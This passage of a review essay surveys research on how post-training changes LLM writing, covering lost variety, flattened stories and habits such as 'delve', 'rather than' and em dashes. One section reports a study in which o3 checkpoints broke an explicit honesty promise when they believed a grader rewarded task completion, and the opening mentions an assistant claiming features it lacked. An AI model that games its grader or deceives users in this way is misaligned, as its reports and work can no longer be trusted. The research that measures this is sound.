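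Exam marking also explains only some of the faults. It can explain why a model gives an exact date when it should admit uncertainty. It doesn't explain flattery, padding or a sales pitch that leaves out the risks, because a test that checks only the final answer doesn't reward those. Training the marketplace assistant on satisfaction, with no exam marking involved, made it claim features despite having information that they were missing.

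The two explanations can both be true. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters and marking schemes have the same effect, because a rater who prefers confident answers also gives "I don't know" a low score. The before-and-after comparisons here can't show how much each contributes, because most of them changed several things at once. Separating the two would require models that differ only in how training treats an admission of ignorance, with some judged by raters and others by an automatic check. The later section on experiments that change the training signal covers training for factuality.

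### Writing for an automatic grader

A model might still tailor its answers to the judge when automatic graders replace human raters. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models' behaviour depended on what they believed a grader would reward. The models were checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities, without any safety training.

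The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second set reverses the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A model whose behaviour depends only on the promise, or only on what the developers want, shouldn't break the promise more often after training on the first set than after training on the second.

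The copy that had learned that the grader rewards task completion broke its promise 40% of the time at an earlier checkpoint and 87% of the time at a late one. For the copy that had learned the opposite, the rate fell from 24% to 9%. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences more, even on matters as trivial as which quotation marks to use.

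Højmark and colleagues didn't measure the quality of prose in this experiment, and their automatic grader didn't favor headings or a confident tone. The beliefs were artificial, and the results come from unfinished models. But the models grew more sensitive to the grader during training that didn't rely on raters' approval. A company that replaced its raters with rubrics and automatic checks might remove a preference for confident prose and still end up with a model that writes whatever it expects the rubric to reward.

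## Style and variety at each stage of training

Training can change how a model writes without changing how often it is right. To measure the change in style, researchers have a base model and its post-trained version continue the opening of a human-written text, then compare both continuations with what the person wrote next. If a habit is common in the post-trained model's continuations but rare in the base model's and in the human text, it probably comes from post-training.

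This comparison can't show which stage of post-training is responsible. Identifying the stage requires a checkpoint from after each one, which is available for only some open models. In both kinds of comparison, base models don't reliably follow instructions, so researchers usually give them only the opening of a text, but ask post-trained models to continue it. Part of any difference between them may come from that request.

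### A style that detectors recognise

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, ran this comparison on scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. Longer texts are more likely to contain a telltale phrase, so they kept only continuations whose length was within 20% of the human continuation's.

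Human continuations overlapped most with a large collection of public text from before 2023, base models' continuations less, and post-trained models' least. Overlap was measured by finding, for each word in a continuation, the longest run of words starting there that also appears in the collection, and then averaging the lengths. The order was the same in all five genres, though the differences were small for opinion pieces.

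The overlap measure shows only that post-training moved the wording away from what people had already published, which isn't a fault in itself. A base model can score high on overlap by reproducing stock passages, and the differences were largest in genres where the collection included text from closely related sources.

Detectors of AI-written text showed a much clearer difference. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base models' continuations. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Machines wrote both sets of text, so these tools seem to detect the style of a chat assistant more than machine authorship. Anand and colleagues had already removed garbled continuations, so gibberish doesn't explain the base models' low rates. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that didn't flag post-trained text more often, and it also flagged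 a lot of human text by mistake.

The difference in prompts explains only some of this. When the researchers gave three post-trained models the same bare opening as the base models, detectors still flagged their text more often than text from their base versions, by 31, 51 and 90 percentage points. The researchers also found that part of the style corresponds to a single internal feature in most of the models.

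A detector measures how distinctive a text is, not its quality. An AI judge found the post-trained continuations more fluent than the base models' about 94% of the time and more relevant 97% of the time. Human evaluators in a small check also favoured the post-trained text. So post-training made the text much easier to recognise and, by these judgements, better.

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, describe the style in more detail. They collected 12,000 human texts, including academic articles, podcast transcripts and film scripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. Six models each continued the first passage for 500 words in the same style. The researchers then compared these continuations with the second passage by counting 66 features of grammar and rhetoric.

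The base versions of Llama 3 used these features at rates close to the human ones, while the post-trained models' rates were much further off. The post-trained models used present participial clauses ("Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring") two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 1.5 to 2 times as often. But GPT-4o used passives that don't name who acted about half as often as people did. Writing guides warn against those passives, so not every feature they discourage is more common in post-trained models.

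Larger models wrote in much the same style as smaller ones. Reinhart and colleagues used a simple statistical classifier to distinguish model text from human text. It was right only about 75% of the time for the base Llama models, but well over 90% of the time for the post-trained models.

The post-trained models wrote dense, noun-heavy prose even when continuing informal speech. That density may suit an abstract, but it would not suit film dialogue. The base models had human-like averages, but that didn't make them good writers; one used the name "Deborah" 308 times in a single document.

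Reinhart and colleagues call the cause "instruction tuning", which here covers everything between the base model and the released one. They suggest that human preferences or the choice of training tasks might be responsible, but Meta and OpenAI haven't published enough about their training to confirm this.

### Stories from successive checkpoints

Anand and colleagues tried to separate the effects of each stage. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning generally leaves the strongest signature, and that later stages add to it in some genres, especially news and scientific abstracts. This fits their results for the Llama and Tülu models but not for Olmo 3, where the clearest effects came after fine-tuning.

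The conclusion is also harder to draw because they measured how much detection dropped when they suppressed the internal feature, not how recognisable each checkpoint's writing was. For the finished Tülu model the drop was only six points, even though Pangram had flagged 99% of its text. A small drop at a late stage could mean that the style had spread beyond that one feature.

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the writing of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model at four checkpoints: the base model, then the model after SFT, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Each checkpoint continued human-written short stories from several cut-off points, the earliest 40% of the way through. Of the stories, 3,023 came from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops, and 100 from a self-publishing website.

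Li and colleagues measured how evenly a story moves between topics, since human writers tend to stay with a subject for a while and then jump. They turned each sentence into a set of numbers representing its meaning, measured the distance from each sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of those distances by their average. On the *New Yorker* stories, the result was 0.105 for the human writers, 0.096 for the base model, 0.089 after SFT and 0.081 after DPO, and the last stage left it unchanged. The finished model's average distance was about the same as the human writers', but its distances varied less.

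They also had a classifier label the emotion in each sentence. The base model was melodramatic, with conflict in about 47% of its sentences, compared with 20% in the human continuations. By the end of training, conflict had fallen to 7.5%, and neutral sentences had risen from 13% to 45%, compared with 29% in the human continuations. Post-training corrected the melodrama but made the writing more neutral than the human continuations. Sadness and warmth, however, stayed fairly stable after SFT.

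The effect of each stage is clearest in the results for style, measured separately from content. Across the *New Yorker* continuations, the base model's style varied about six times as much as the human authors' did. Imitation training (SFT) reduced this to 0.84 times the human level. Preference training (DPO) reduced it to 0.49 times, removing about two-fifths of the variety left after SFT. The model's style also moved further from the human authors' style at both stages.

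The finished model also wrote in nearly the same style whether the opening it was continuing came from *The New Yorker* or a self-publishing website. The three collections of human stories differed by as much as 0.61 on the researchers' measure of stylistic distance, but the model's continuations of them differed by at most 0.01.

One objection is that good editors also cut melodrama and smooth out erratic prose. Li and colleagues reply that the finished model's stories were well below the human level of emotional intensity and differed most from the professionally edited stories. This is a reasonable answer, but they had no readers judge the stories, and they make no claim about whether the flatter ones are worse.

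### More predictable, especially to its own family

When Nik Khah and Bahreini used checkpoints as judges, the preference for predictable stories barely changed across them. They also had the same checkpoints write 1,389 very short stories, and counted a story as unsurprising if another model gave its tokens high probabilities.

The study used two kinds of reader, one of which was a base model from a different family than the model that wrote the stories. With this reader, Olmo 2's stories were 9.2% less surprising after SFT than before it, and 7.0% less surprising after DPO than before SFT. For Zephyr, the other family tested, the drops were 24.9% and 24.0%. By this measure, SFT caused the whole drop and DPO reversed a little of it.

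The second measure compared how well a family's finished model and its base model predicted each of the family's stories. This shows how much training had made the family's own writing more predictable to the model. By this measure, the stories kept becoming more predictable during DPO, which accounted for about 45% of the change from base to DPO in Olmo 2 and about a third in Zephyr. Models predict their own output well, which inflates the difference between the first and last checkpoints. But the finished Olmo 2 model wrote neither the SFT stories nor the DPO stories, and the DPO stories were still clearly more predictable by this measure.

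Perhaps SFT taught the models common ways of telling a story, while DPO added habits peculiar to each model family. An outside model wouldn't predict those habits, so measuring surprise with that model wouldn't identify them as habits.

The same researchers tried to get less predictable stories out of Zephyr. Asking it for a story it was unlikely to write had no clear effect. Making its word choice more random made the stories less predictable but also damaged them. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, hasn't existed for centuries. The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. The sample is tiny and the model is small, but the result is a good reason not to assume that more predictable writing is worse.

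### Same recipe, different examples

Early researchers mostly blamed the preference stage for the loss of variety. According to Skobelev and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. The paper found no meaningful difference in variety on instruction-following, so the effect depended on the task.

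Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, compared 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models. The oldest had only been fine-tuned to follow instructions, the next had RLHF as well, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had further training for conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo reused the same plots and names, such as Amara and Rachel, whatever kind of author the prompt asked it to imitate. Hamilton attributes this to too much alignment training in general. But the clear change came after the conversational training, since the model with RLHF looked much more like its predecessor.

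Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, better separated the effects of method and data by comparing two versions of Olmo 3: Think, which reasons before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, but with different data. The researchers had each 7-billion-parameter checkpoint answer every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks ranging from mathematics to stories, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

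The Think model lost 62% of the base model's variety during SFT and only another 4 percentage points during DPO. Its fine-tuning examples came from just two other models. The Instruct model started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and then trained on examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. This second round of fine-tuning typically restored about 40% of the variety the first had removed, leaving the model 38% below the base. DPO then removed another 23 percentage points.

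Making the Think model answer without reasoning first didn't restore its variety, so the reasoning format didn't cause the loss. A third version of Olmo 3, trained without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of the base model's variety. An AI judge preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but found the third version's stories no better than the base model's.

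Skobelev and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments showed that imitation moves a model towards the variety of its examples, so it can make the model's output more or less varied. Before that training, three of their four models typically repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as people did on surveys. On coding problems, the models repeated themselves 0.74 to 1.64 times as much as people did.

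The tests covered survey answers and code, not prose. But the principle still applies to Olmo 3, because a model that imitates two other models will tend to pick up whatever narrowness they have.

### Two ways to count variety

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They counted only outputs good enough to use, and found that preference-trained models offer more variety.

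On 108 open-ended programming tasks, Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models' working programs were less varied than base models', but the trained models wrote so many more working programs that they still produced more distinct ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a base model writes 100 short programs. Only 20 run, and 18 of those do different things. A preference-trained model also writes 100 programs, of which 80 run and 40 do different things. Only 50% of the trained model's working programs are distinct, against 90% for the base model, but it produces 40 different working programs instead of 18.

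For stories, they had to rely on an AI judge. It gave each story a quality score between 0 and 1 and each pair a similarity score, s. The variety of a pair was then:

q₁ × q₂ × (1 − s)

This formula counts quality twice. Two polished stories that each score 0.9 for quality and have a similarity of 0.6 get 0.32. Two rougher stories that each score 0.5 and have a similarity of 0.2 get only 0.20. Preference-trained models scored higher on this measure too. But if the judge gives higher scores for the polish that preference training adds, as the audits of AI judges suggest it might, some of the extra measured variety comes from that bias. The programming result is stronger because whether a program runs doesn't depend on the judge's scoring.

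The right measure of variety depends on who is affected. A writer who asks for twenty ideas and throws away the bad ones benefits from having more usable ideas. Someone who reads many finished texts by different users of the same model mostly sees the ones good enough to keep, so variety among good texts matters more to them. Preference training reduced that kind of variety in Shypula and colleagues' programming tasks.

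The change in variety also depends on whether wording or meaning is compared. In the Think model's stories, variety in word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on Karouzos and colleagues' scale, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By another of their measures, 16 stories from the base model amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for the trained model.

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) describes a related pattern in 1.1 million poems by 16 open models. The models had large vocabularies, so a count of distinct words would make them look inventive, but they relied heavily on a small part of those vocabularies. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The study covered only finished models, so its results can't show when in training the pattern began.

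Some lost variety is not worth keeping, because wrong answers differ from one another in many ways and a model that stops giving them becomes less varied. On one coding test, less than 10% of the variety Olmo 3 lost was among correct answers, compared with 83% on a test of instruction-following. There is no equivalent check for essays or stories, because nobody can list the correct ones.

### Imitation or preference?

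The table shows what remained after each stage. Lower figures mean less variety, more even movement between topics or more predictable text.

| Measure and model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of meaning, Olmo 3 Think (base = 100) | 100 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Variety of meaning, Olmo 3 Instruct (base = 100) | 100 | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| Unevenness of topic changes, Olmo 32B (human = 100) | 92 | 85 | 78 | 78 |
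| Variety of style across stories, Olmo 32B (human = 100) | 603 | 84 | 49 | 52 |
| Variety of style for one opening, Olmo 32B (base = 100) | 100 | 83 | 37–43 | 37–43 |
| Surprise to an outside model, Olmo 2 (base = 100) | 100 | 91 | 93 | 92 |
| Surprise to an outside model, Zephyr (base = 100) | 100 | 75 | 76 | – |

Imitation had the larger effect on most of these measures. It accounts for nearly all of the variety the Think model lost and all of the increase in predictability to an outside reader. The preference stage still had a sizable effect on the Instruct model, where DPO removed 23 of the 66 points of variety lost, or about a third. Those 23 points were 37% of the variety left after SFT, almost the same proportion as the 38% lost before DPO.

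Preference training affects stylistic variety most when the model gets the same opening several times. Li and colleagues compared the five continuations that each checkpoint wrote for one opening and found that about 70% of the loss of stylistic variety came after SFT. Typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar wording, would produce this kind of sameness.

The figures for SFT probably include some effects of the prompt, because most of these studies changed the prompt format between the base model and the SFT checkpoint. The step from SFT to DPO doesn't have this problem, but the DPO column isn't a direct measure of human approval, because the Instruct model was trained partly on preference pairs that GPT models had judged.

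The SFT column may also reflect some approval-based training indirectly, because some of the Instruct model's training examples came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had already trained on human preferences.

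## Words and constructions traced back to training

Measures of overall style show when a model's prose changes during training, but they combine hundreds of features, and raters may have favoured only a few of them. A single word or construction is easier to trace because researchers can count it in human and model writing, test whether raters and reward models favour it, and look for it in the training data. They have taken several of these steps for a few well-known habits, including "delve", "rather than" and the em dash, but nobody has taken all of them for one habit in one model.

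### "Delve" and other overused words

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, some words became far more common in scientific writing. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words whose use had jumped between 2020 and 2024. They set aside words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron". They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write abstracts from summaries of real ones, and kept only the words it used more than people did. This left 21 words, including "delves", "underscores" and "surpasses".

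These words are far rarer in news, Wikipedia and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so ChatGPT probably didn't pick them up simply because they were common in its training text. A journalist had suggested that "delve" came from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria, but Juzek and Ward found no variety of English in which the words were especially common. For most varieties, though, they had only about a million words of text, which is a fairly weak test for rare words.

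They then tested whether raters like the words. They recruited 201 people in India to compare pairs of abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 had written about the same paper, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). When the first sentence contained "delve", they chose the version without the words about 58% of the time (p = 0.023). In the other pairs, they chose the version with the words very slightly more often, a difference well within chance.

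This is the opposite of what the rater explanation predicts, but it doesn't refute that explanation. ChatGPT had to include the words whether or not they suited the paper, which probably made some abstracts worse. "Delve" was also notorious by the time of the experiment in 2024. The raters whose choices shaped ChatGPT-3.5 worked before the word became a joke, so the experiment can't show what they thought of it.

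A follow-up paper, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared the base and Instruct versions of a small Llama 3.2 model by having each continue about 9,850 biomedical abstracts from the halfway point. The Instruct version used the verb "underscore" about 125 times per million words, and the base version about 4 times. "Nuanced" had the largest proportional increase, from 0.6 to 51 per million, though the base version used it only once or twice. Of the 814 words that the Instruct version used significantly more than the base version, 813 were also more common in its output than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

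For the new preference test, Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from a list of keywords. Juzek and Ward discarded any that contained the notorious words. They scored the rest by how heavily they used the words that had become more common between the base and Instruct versions, and picked 30 pairs of similar length with a large gap in score. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Nearly half of the participants were excluded, mainly for failing attention checks or answering too fast. The rest made 4,039 choices, and picked the text with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

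The evidence for even this small preference is weaker than the main test's p < 0.01 suggests, because that test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20 of them. A second analysis accounts for the repeated choices, but it compares the 52.4% with zero rather than with 50%, the rate expected by chance. The published figures imply that the result is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

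If the 52.4% preference is real, it would multiply the odds of using the favoured wording by about 2.6, according to the amplification formula with β at 0.1. But the verb "underscore" became 29 times as common. The preference for any one word is also presumably smaller than 52.4%, which was for a whole text full of such words. Raters' taste could explain a 29-fold increase only if the penalty for drifting from the starting model were very weak, or if the raters in Meta's training liked the words much more than these participants did.

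"Nuanced" fits the explanation worst. In the pairs where the higher-scoring text contained it, participants chose that text 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out, as "delve" did. They also consider human feedback the most plausible cause of the difference between the two Llama versions, arguing that nobody has linked instruction tuning to overused words. But Llama Instruct also went through supervised fine-tuning, and in the Olmo models that stage often changed the writing more than preference training did.

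### "Rather than" and "not X, but Y"

Much of the complaint in 2026 is about a construction in which the writer denies one thing to assert another, as in "it's not a tool, it's a partner". The headline of Will Oremus's article in The Atlantic in July 2026 called it the most famous AI writing tic and the most mysterious. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry study, *AI tells*, in which Druck and colleagues compared 90,000 articles by nine recent models with 10,000 human web articles from before ChatGPT. GPT-6 Astra used this kind of corrective phrasing about 12 times as often as people did.

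Zamaraeva and colleagues focus on "rather than" in papers from their own field, natural language processing. The phrase appeared 0.134 times per 1,000 words in 2019 (4,744 papers) and 0.993 times in 2026 (1,821 papers). The average paper used it less than once in 2019 and eight times in 2026. "X, not Y" also became about four times as common, while "instead of" and "as opposed to" became rarer.

Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate without knowing which year each came from. One was annoyed by 1.6% of the uses from 2019 and 11.5% of those from 2026. The other was annoyed by none from 2019 and 8.3% from 2026. They rarely agreed on which uses were annoying. But the phrase is now so frequent that, by the researchers' estimate, about half of 2026 papers contain at least one use that would annoy a given annotator, compared with about 1% or fewer of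 2019 papers. Both annotators expected this result, though they couldn't apply that expectation to individual sentences.

The annoying uses tended to praise the chosen option and disparage the rejected one, sometimes by rejecting a position that nobody would hold. In another irritating kind, the writer disowns a stronger claim they could have made, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". Two language models that classified the uses found none of this kind in their samples from 2019 papers, but it made up about 28% of a sample from papers written by GPT-5.6-sol. It also became more common when Claude and GPT-6-sol revised their papers after a critical review. Reviewers' complaints about overclaiming may prompt such disclaimers, but the study doesn't test that.

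A contrast can also be useful. If someone says a faster processor didn't speed up their computer, it helps to hear that the problem is the disk and not the processor. If nobody has mentioned the processor, ruling it out adds nothing. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) used this distinction to study the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). They first checked whether each use was defective, for example because it denied something true or attributed a view to someone who didn't hold it. They then asked whether the context gave any reason to consider X, and whether rejecting X told the reader anything new.

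Five commercial models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers. The human figure comes from only 38 uses, in answers to different prompts, so the ratios are rough. Of the models' 307 uses, 45.9% served a purpose, 52.8% were correct but unneeded, and 1.3% were defective. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled the uses, and people then audited the labels. Two human annotators independently sorted 100 cases into the three main groups and agreed on 77.

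People also write unneeded contrasts. Peng and colleagues applied the same test to 33 of the human uses and found a third of them unneeded. The models used the construction more often, and a larger share of their uses was unneeded. A fact-checker would have passed nearly all of them, so the fault is a lack of substance much more than inaccuracy.

### Whether raters reward the contrast

Zamaraeva and colleagues searched four public preference datasets for several kinds of contrast. The table shows how much each kind multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen, after adjusting for length. The earlier example of a phrase spreading through training used the HelpSteer3 figure for "rather than", 1.24.

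| Form | HelpSteer2 (people judged) | HelpSteer3 (people judged) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4 judged) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o judged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| instead of | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| not only X but Y | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| not X but Y | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| X, not Y | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |

People favoured "rather than" more than the AI judges did, the reverse of the pattern for emojis and flattery. Replacing human raters with GPT-4o should therefore have weakened the "rather than" habit.

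Raters may choose answers containing "rather than" because careful answers that weigh two options often contain it, so the figures don't show that people like the phrase itself. Human raters favoured answers containing "instead of" about as much, yet that phrase became rarer in papers while "rather than" became seven times as common. If raters' choices cause the habit, something else must determine its wording.

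To isolate the effect of "rather than", Zamaraeva and colleagues gave four open reward models three versions of 424 sentences from papers: the original, one without the "rather than" clause, and one with that clause replaced by another of the same length that made no contrast. All four models usually scored the original above the shortened version, but adding the replacement clause raised scores by more than half as much as adding the original clause. Much of the apparent preference for the phrase was therefore a preference for longer sentences.

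The four models still scored the original above the replacement in 67 to 71% of cases, with an average advantage of 0.26 to 1.13 points. If these scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, the average advantage corresponds to odds of about 1.3 to 3.1 to 1, in some cases well above the human figures in the table. Three of the four models also gave more credit to clauses that had annoyed one annotator than to clauses the same annotator found legitimate, though the other annotator's labels showed no such pattern. All four models come from the same family. Because the test used only one replacement per sentence, it can't fully separate the effect of the contrast from the effect of the clause's meaning.

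Peng and colleagues compared each Mandarin original, which denied X before asserting Y, with a version that put the assertion first ("Y, not X"). Where the contrast was unneeded, three of five reward models preferred the original order in 68 to 77% of comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth had a weaker preference for it, and the fifth preferred the reverse. Both versions deny X, so this is evidence of a preference for a particular word order. The researchers also tested versions without the denial. Among pairs that another model had rated equal in general quality, all five reward models chose the version with the denial more often than the one without, though two did so only 53 to 54% of the time.

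Whether the contrast was needed seemed to make little difference to AI judges. On a scale where 0.5 is a tie, Claude Sonnet 5.5's average preference for keeping the denial was 0.632 when it served a purpose and 0.630 when the context didn't call for it. One answer said that Lionel Messi's World Cup title came not from finally winning but from twenty years of effort, although nobody had suggested otherwise. The judge called the sentence slightly odd logically but still preferred it because it read smoothly and passionately. GPT-6.1-sol's preference was much weaker, at 0.519 for unneeded contrasts, but it was also about the same whether or not the contrast was needed.

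Raters and developers may also encourage contrasts such as "not X but Y" by asking for honesty. In the UltraFeedback dataset, models wrote answers under randomly assigned instructions, so the effect of each instruction can be measured. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest multiplied the odds of using "rather than" by 1.15 and "not X but Y" by 1.34, but multiplied the odds of "not only X but Y" by 0.68. Asking models to state their confidence explicitly didn't make any of these forms more common.

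Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that a disclaimer can look careful and honest in a single answer and becomes tiresome only with repetition, which a rater comparing two answers never sees. Their evidence for the link with honesty comes from 2023 models following an instruction, and nobody has yet shown that training a model to be honest has the same effect.

### The same open model, two trends

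Both teams also tested Tülu 3's checkpoints, and their results seem to conflict. Peng and colleagues found that the Mandarin construction became more common after SFT and again after DPO. Its use also rose after SFT in the four other model families they tested, and after DPO in OLMo 2, the only other family with a DPO checkpoint. Zamaraeva and colleagues had each Tülu 3 checkpoint write papers from real titles and abstracts, and found that "rather than" was no more common in the final model than after SFT.

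The table gives the English results, along with those for commercial models. The GPT models worked from a larger set of titles and abstracts, so their originals differ slightly.

| Author | Uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words, from 2019 abstracts | From 2026 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Original papers (Tülu and Claude set) | 0.07 | 1.11 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 0.09 | 0.22 |
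| Tülu 3 8B, final | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Original papers (GPT set) | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |

The results disagree partly because one team counted a Mandarin construction in answers to general questions, while the other counted an English phrase in research papers. In Tülu 3's preference data, GPT-4o barely favoured answers with "rather than" and chose answers with the English "not X but Y" less often, so little or no change in English isn't surprising.

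The changes are also tiny. In Mandarin, DPO added about one use for every 65,000 characters that Tülu 3 wrote. The rise in OLMo 2 after SFT becomes a fall without the answers that hit the length limit. In English, only 3 of the 45 papers that Tülu 3 wrote from 2019 abstracts after SFT contained "rather than", compared with 6 after DPO and 3 at the end of training. Samples that small could hide a modest rise or fall.

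Raters or judges probably did not cause the Mandarin increase by favouring the construction. Among the roughly 272,000 pairs in Tülu 3's preference data, it appeared in 86 chosen and 75 rejected answers. Among the roughly 377,000 pairs in OLMo 2's, it appeared in 253 chosen and 200 rejected answers. After Peng and colleagues adjusted for length and the proportion of Chinese text, the odds ratios were 0.95 and 1.04, neither distinguishable from 1. DPO could still have raised the rate indirectly, by favouring some broader style in which the construction is common.

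More importantly, the studies agree that these open models don't use the construction much. In Mandarin, 10 of the 12 open checkpoints used it less than about half as often as human writers. In English, Tülu 3 used it about as often as the original authors did for 2019 papers, and much less often than they did for 2026 papers. The heavy use comes from recent commercial models, whose training is mostly secret. Preference training on public data evidently doesn't cause heavy use by itself, at least in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

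A comparison of OpenAI's models also suggests that the cause is fairly recent. GPT-4o, from 2024, used "rather than" no more often than 2019 papers did, while GPT-5.6-sol used it about 15 times as often. OpenAI had been training on human preferences since before GPT-4o, so some later change must matter. It could be different raters, more AI judges, more emphasis on sounding calibrated, or training examples written by other models.

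The growth of training with verifiable rewards could also explain "it's not X, it's Y". Zamaraeva and colleagues report that Eryk Salvaggio, in a May 2026 essay, blames this stage of training for the construction. The timing fits. Solving a problem often means ruling out one answer before settling on another, and a model could conceivably carry that pattern into ordinary prose.

But Tülu 3's last training stage, which used verifiable rewards, didn't make "rather than" more common. The same kind of training barely changed the style of Olmo 3's stories. These results are only weak evidence against Salvaggio's view, because commercial companies may do far more of this training than the makers of small open models. Settling the question would take checkpoints from a model that has the habit, and no company has released those.

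Suppressing one phrase may also make a similar one more common. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers, it used "rather than" less often and "X, not Y" more often, with the latter rising from 1.23 to 1.77 uses per 1,000 words in the papers based on 2019 abstracts. It rarely swapped one for the other within the same sentence, so it mostly removed some contrasts and added others. Zamaraeva and colleagues used Claude to draft parts of their own paper and had to delete ten instances of "rather than" by hand.

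### Elias and the lighthouse

Character names are easier to trace than constructions because some of the names models use are very rare in human fiction. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used simple prompts such as "Write a story." to collect 20,000 stories from small models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the Olmo models. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "Elara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", and more than half had a lighthouse.

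"Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in these stories, about 900 times its rate in a collection of contemporary novels. Olmo 3's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. The name was almost as rare in fiction from the original web text, at 4 per million, but reached 53 per million in the stories used for post-training. "Elara", which hardly occurs in the novels, reached 108 per million in the post-training stories. A name so rare in human fiction probably got there through stories that other models had written. If so, Olmo learned to overuse such names at least partly by imitation.

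Post-training involved 78,958 stories, of which 3,053 contained one of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This increase does not establish that judges favour lighthouse stories, because the preference figure counts only the chosen answers. If the rejected answers mentioned lighthouses as often, preference training would not have favoured them. The makers of Olmo could also have drawn the data for each stage from different sources, and the share varied between sources from under 2% to more than 20%.

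The finished models use these words far more than the training stories do. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction or sexual, so a quiet tale about a lighthouse keeper may be among the safest left. A simpler possibility is that lighthouses are much more common in answers to the vaguest requests in the training data. Those are the only requests that a bare "Write a story" resembles, since people who want fan fiction ask for particular characters. The researchers say they saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts, but they give no figures.

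Which names models overuse may matter less than their tendency to settle on a few. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested 20 models on 44,782 stories in four languages. When told to avoid a list of overused names, a model repeated new ones, and more of the new names were invented. The chance that two randomly drawn characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4% with a method that counted the names already used and picked less common ones from the model's suggestions. If "Elias" were removed from the training data, models would probably still reuse some other name. This fits the sharpening described earlier, in which training makes already likely outputs even more likely.

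### Em dashes

The leading explanation for models' use of the em dash begins before any rater is involved. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, traces it to Markdown, a way of formatting plain text with symbols, such as asterisks for bold and hyphens for lists. Markdown is common on programmers' sites and in the text that models learn from. Freeburg argues that models learn to mark boundaries between ideas with dashes and other symbols. When told to write ordinary prose, they drop the headings and lists but keep the em dash because it is also normal punctuation. Human raters who like clear, organised writing then reinforce its use.

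Freeburg tested this by asking models for essays under three sets of instructions. The table gives the number of em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Model | No restriction | Told to avoid Markdown | Also told to avoid em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
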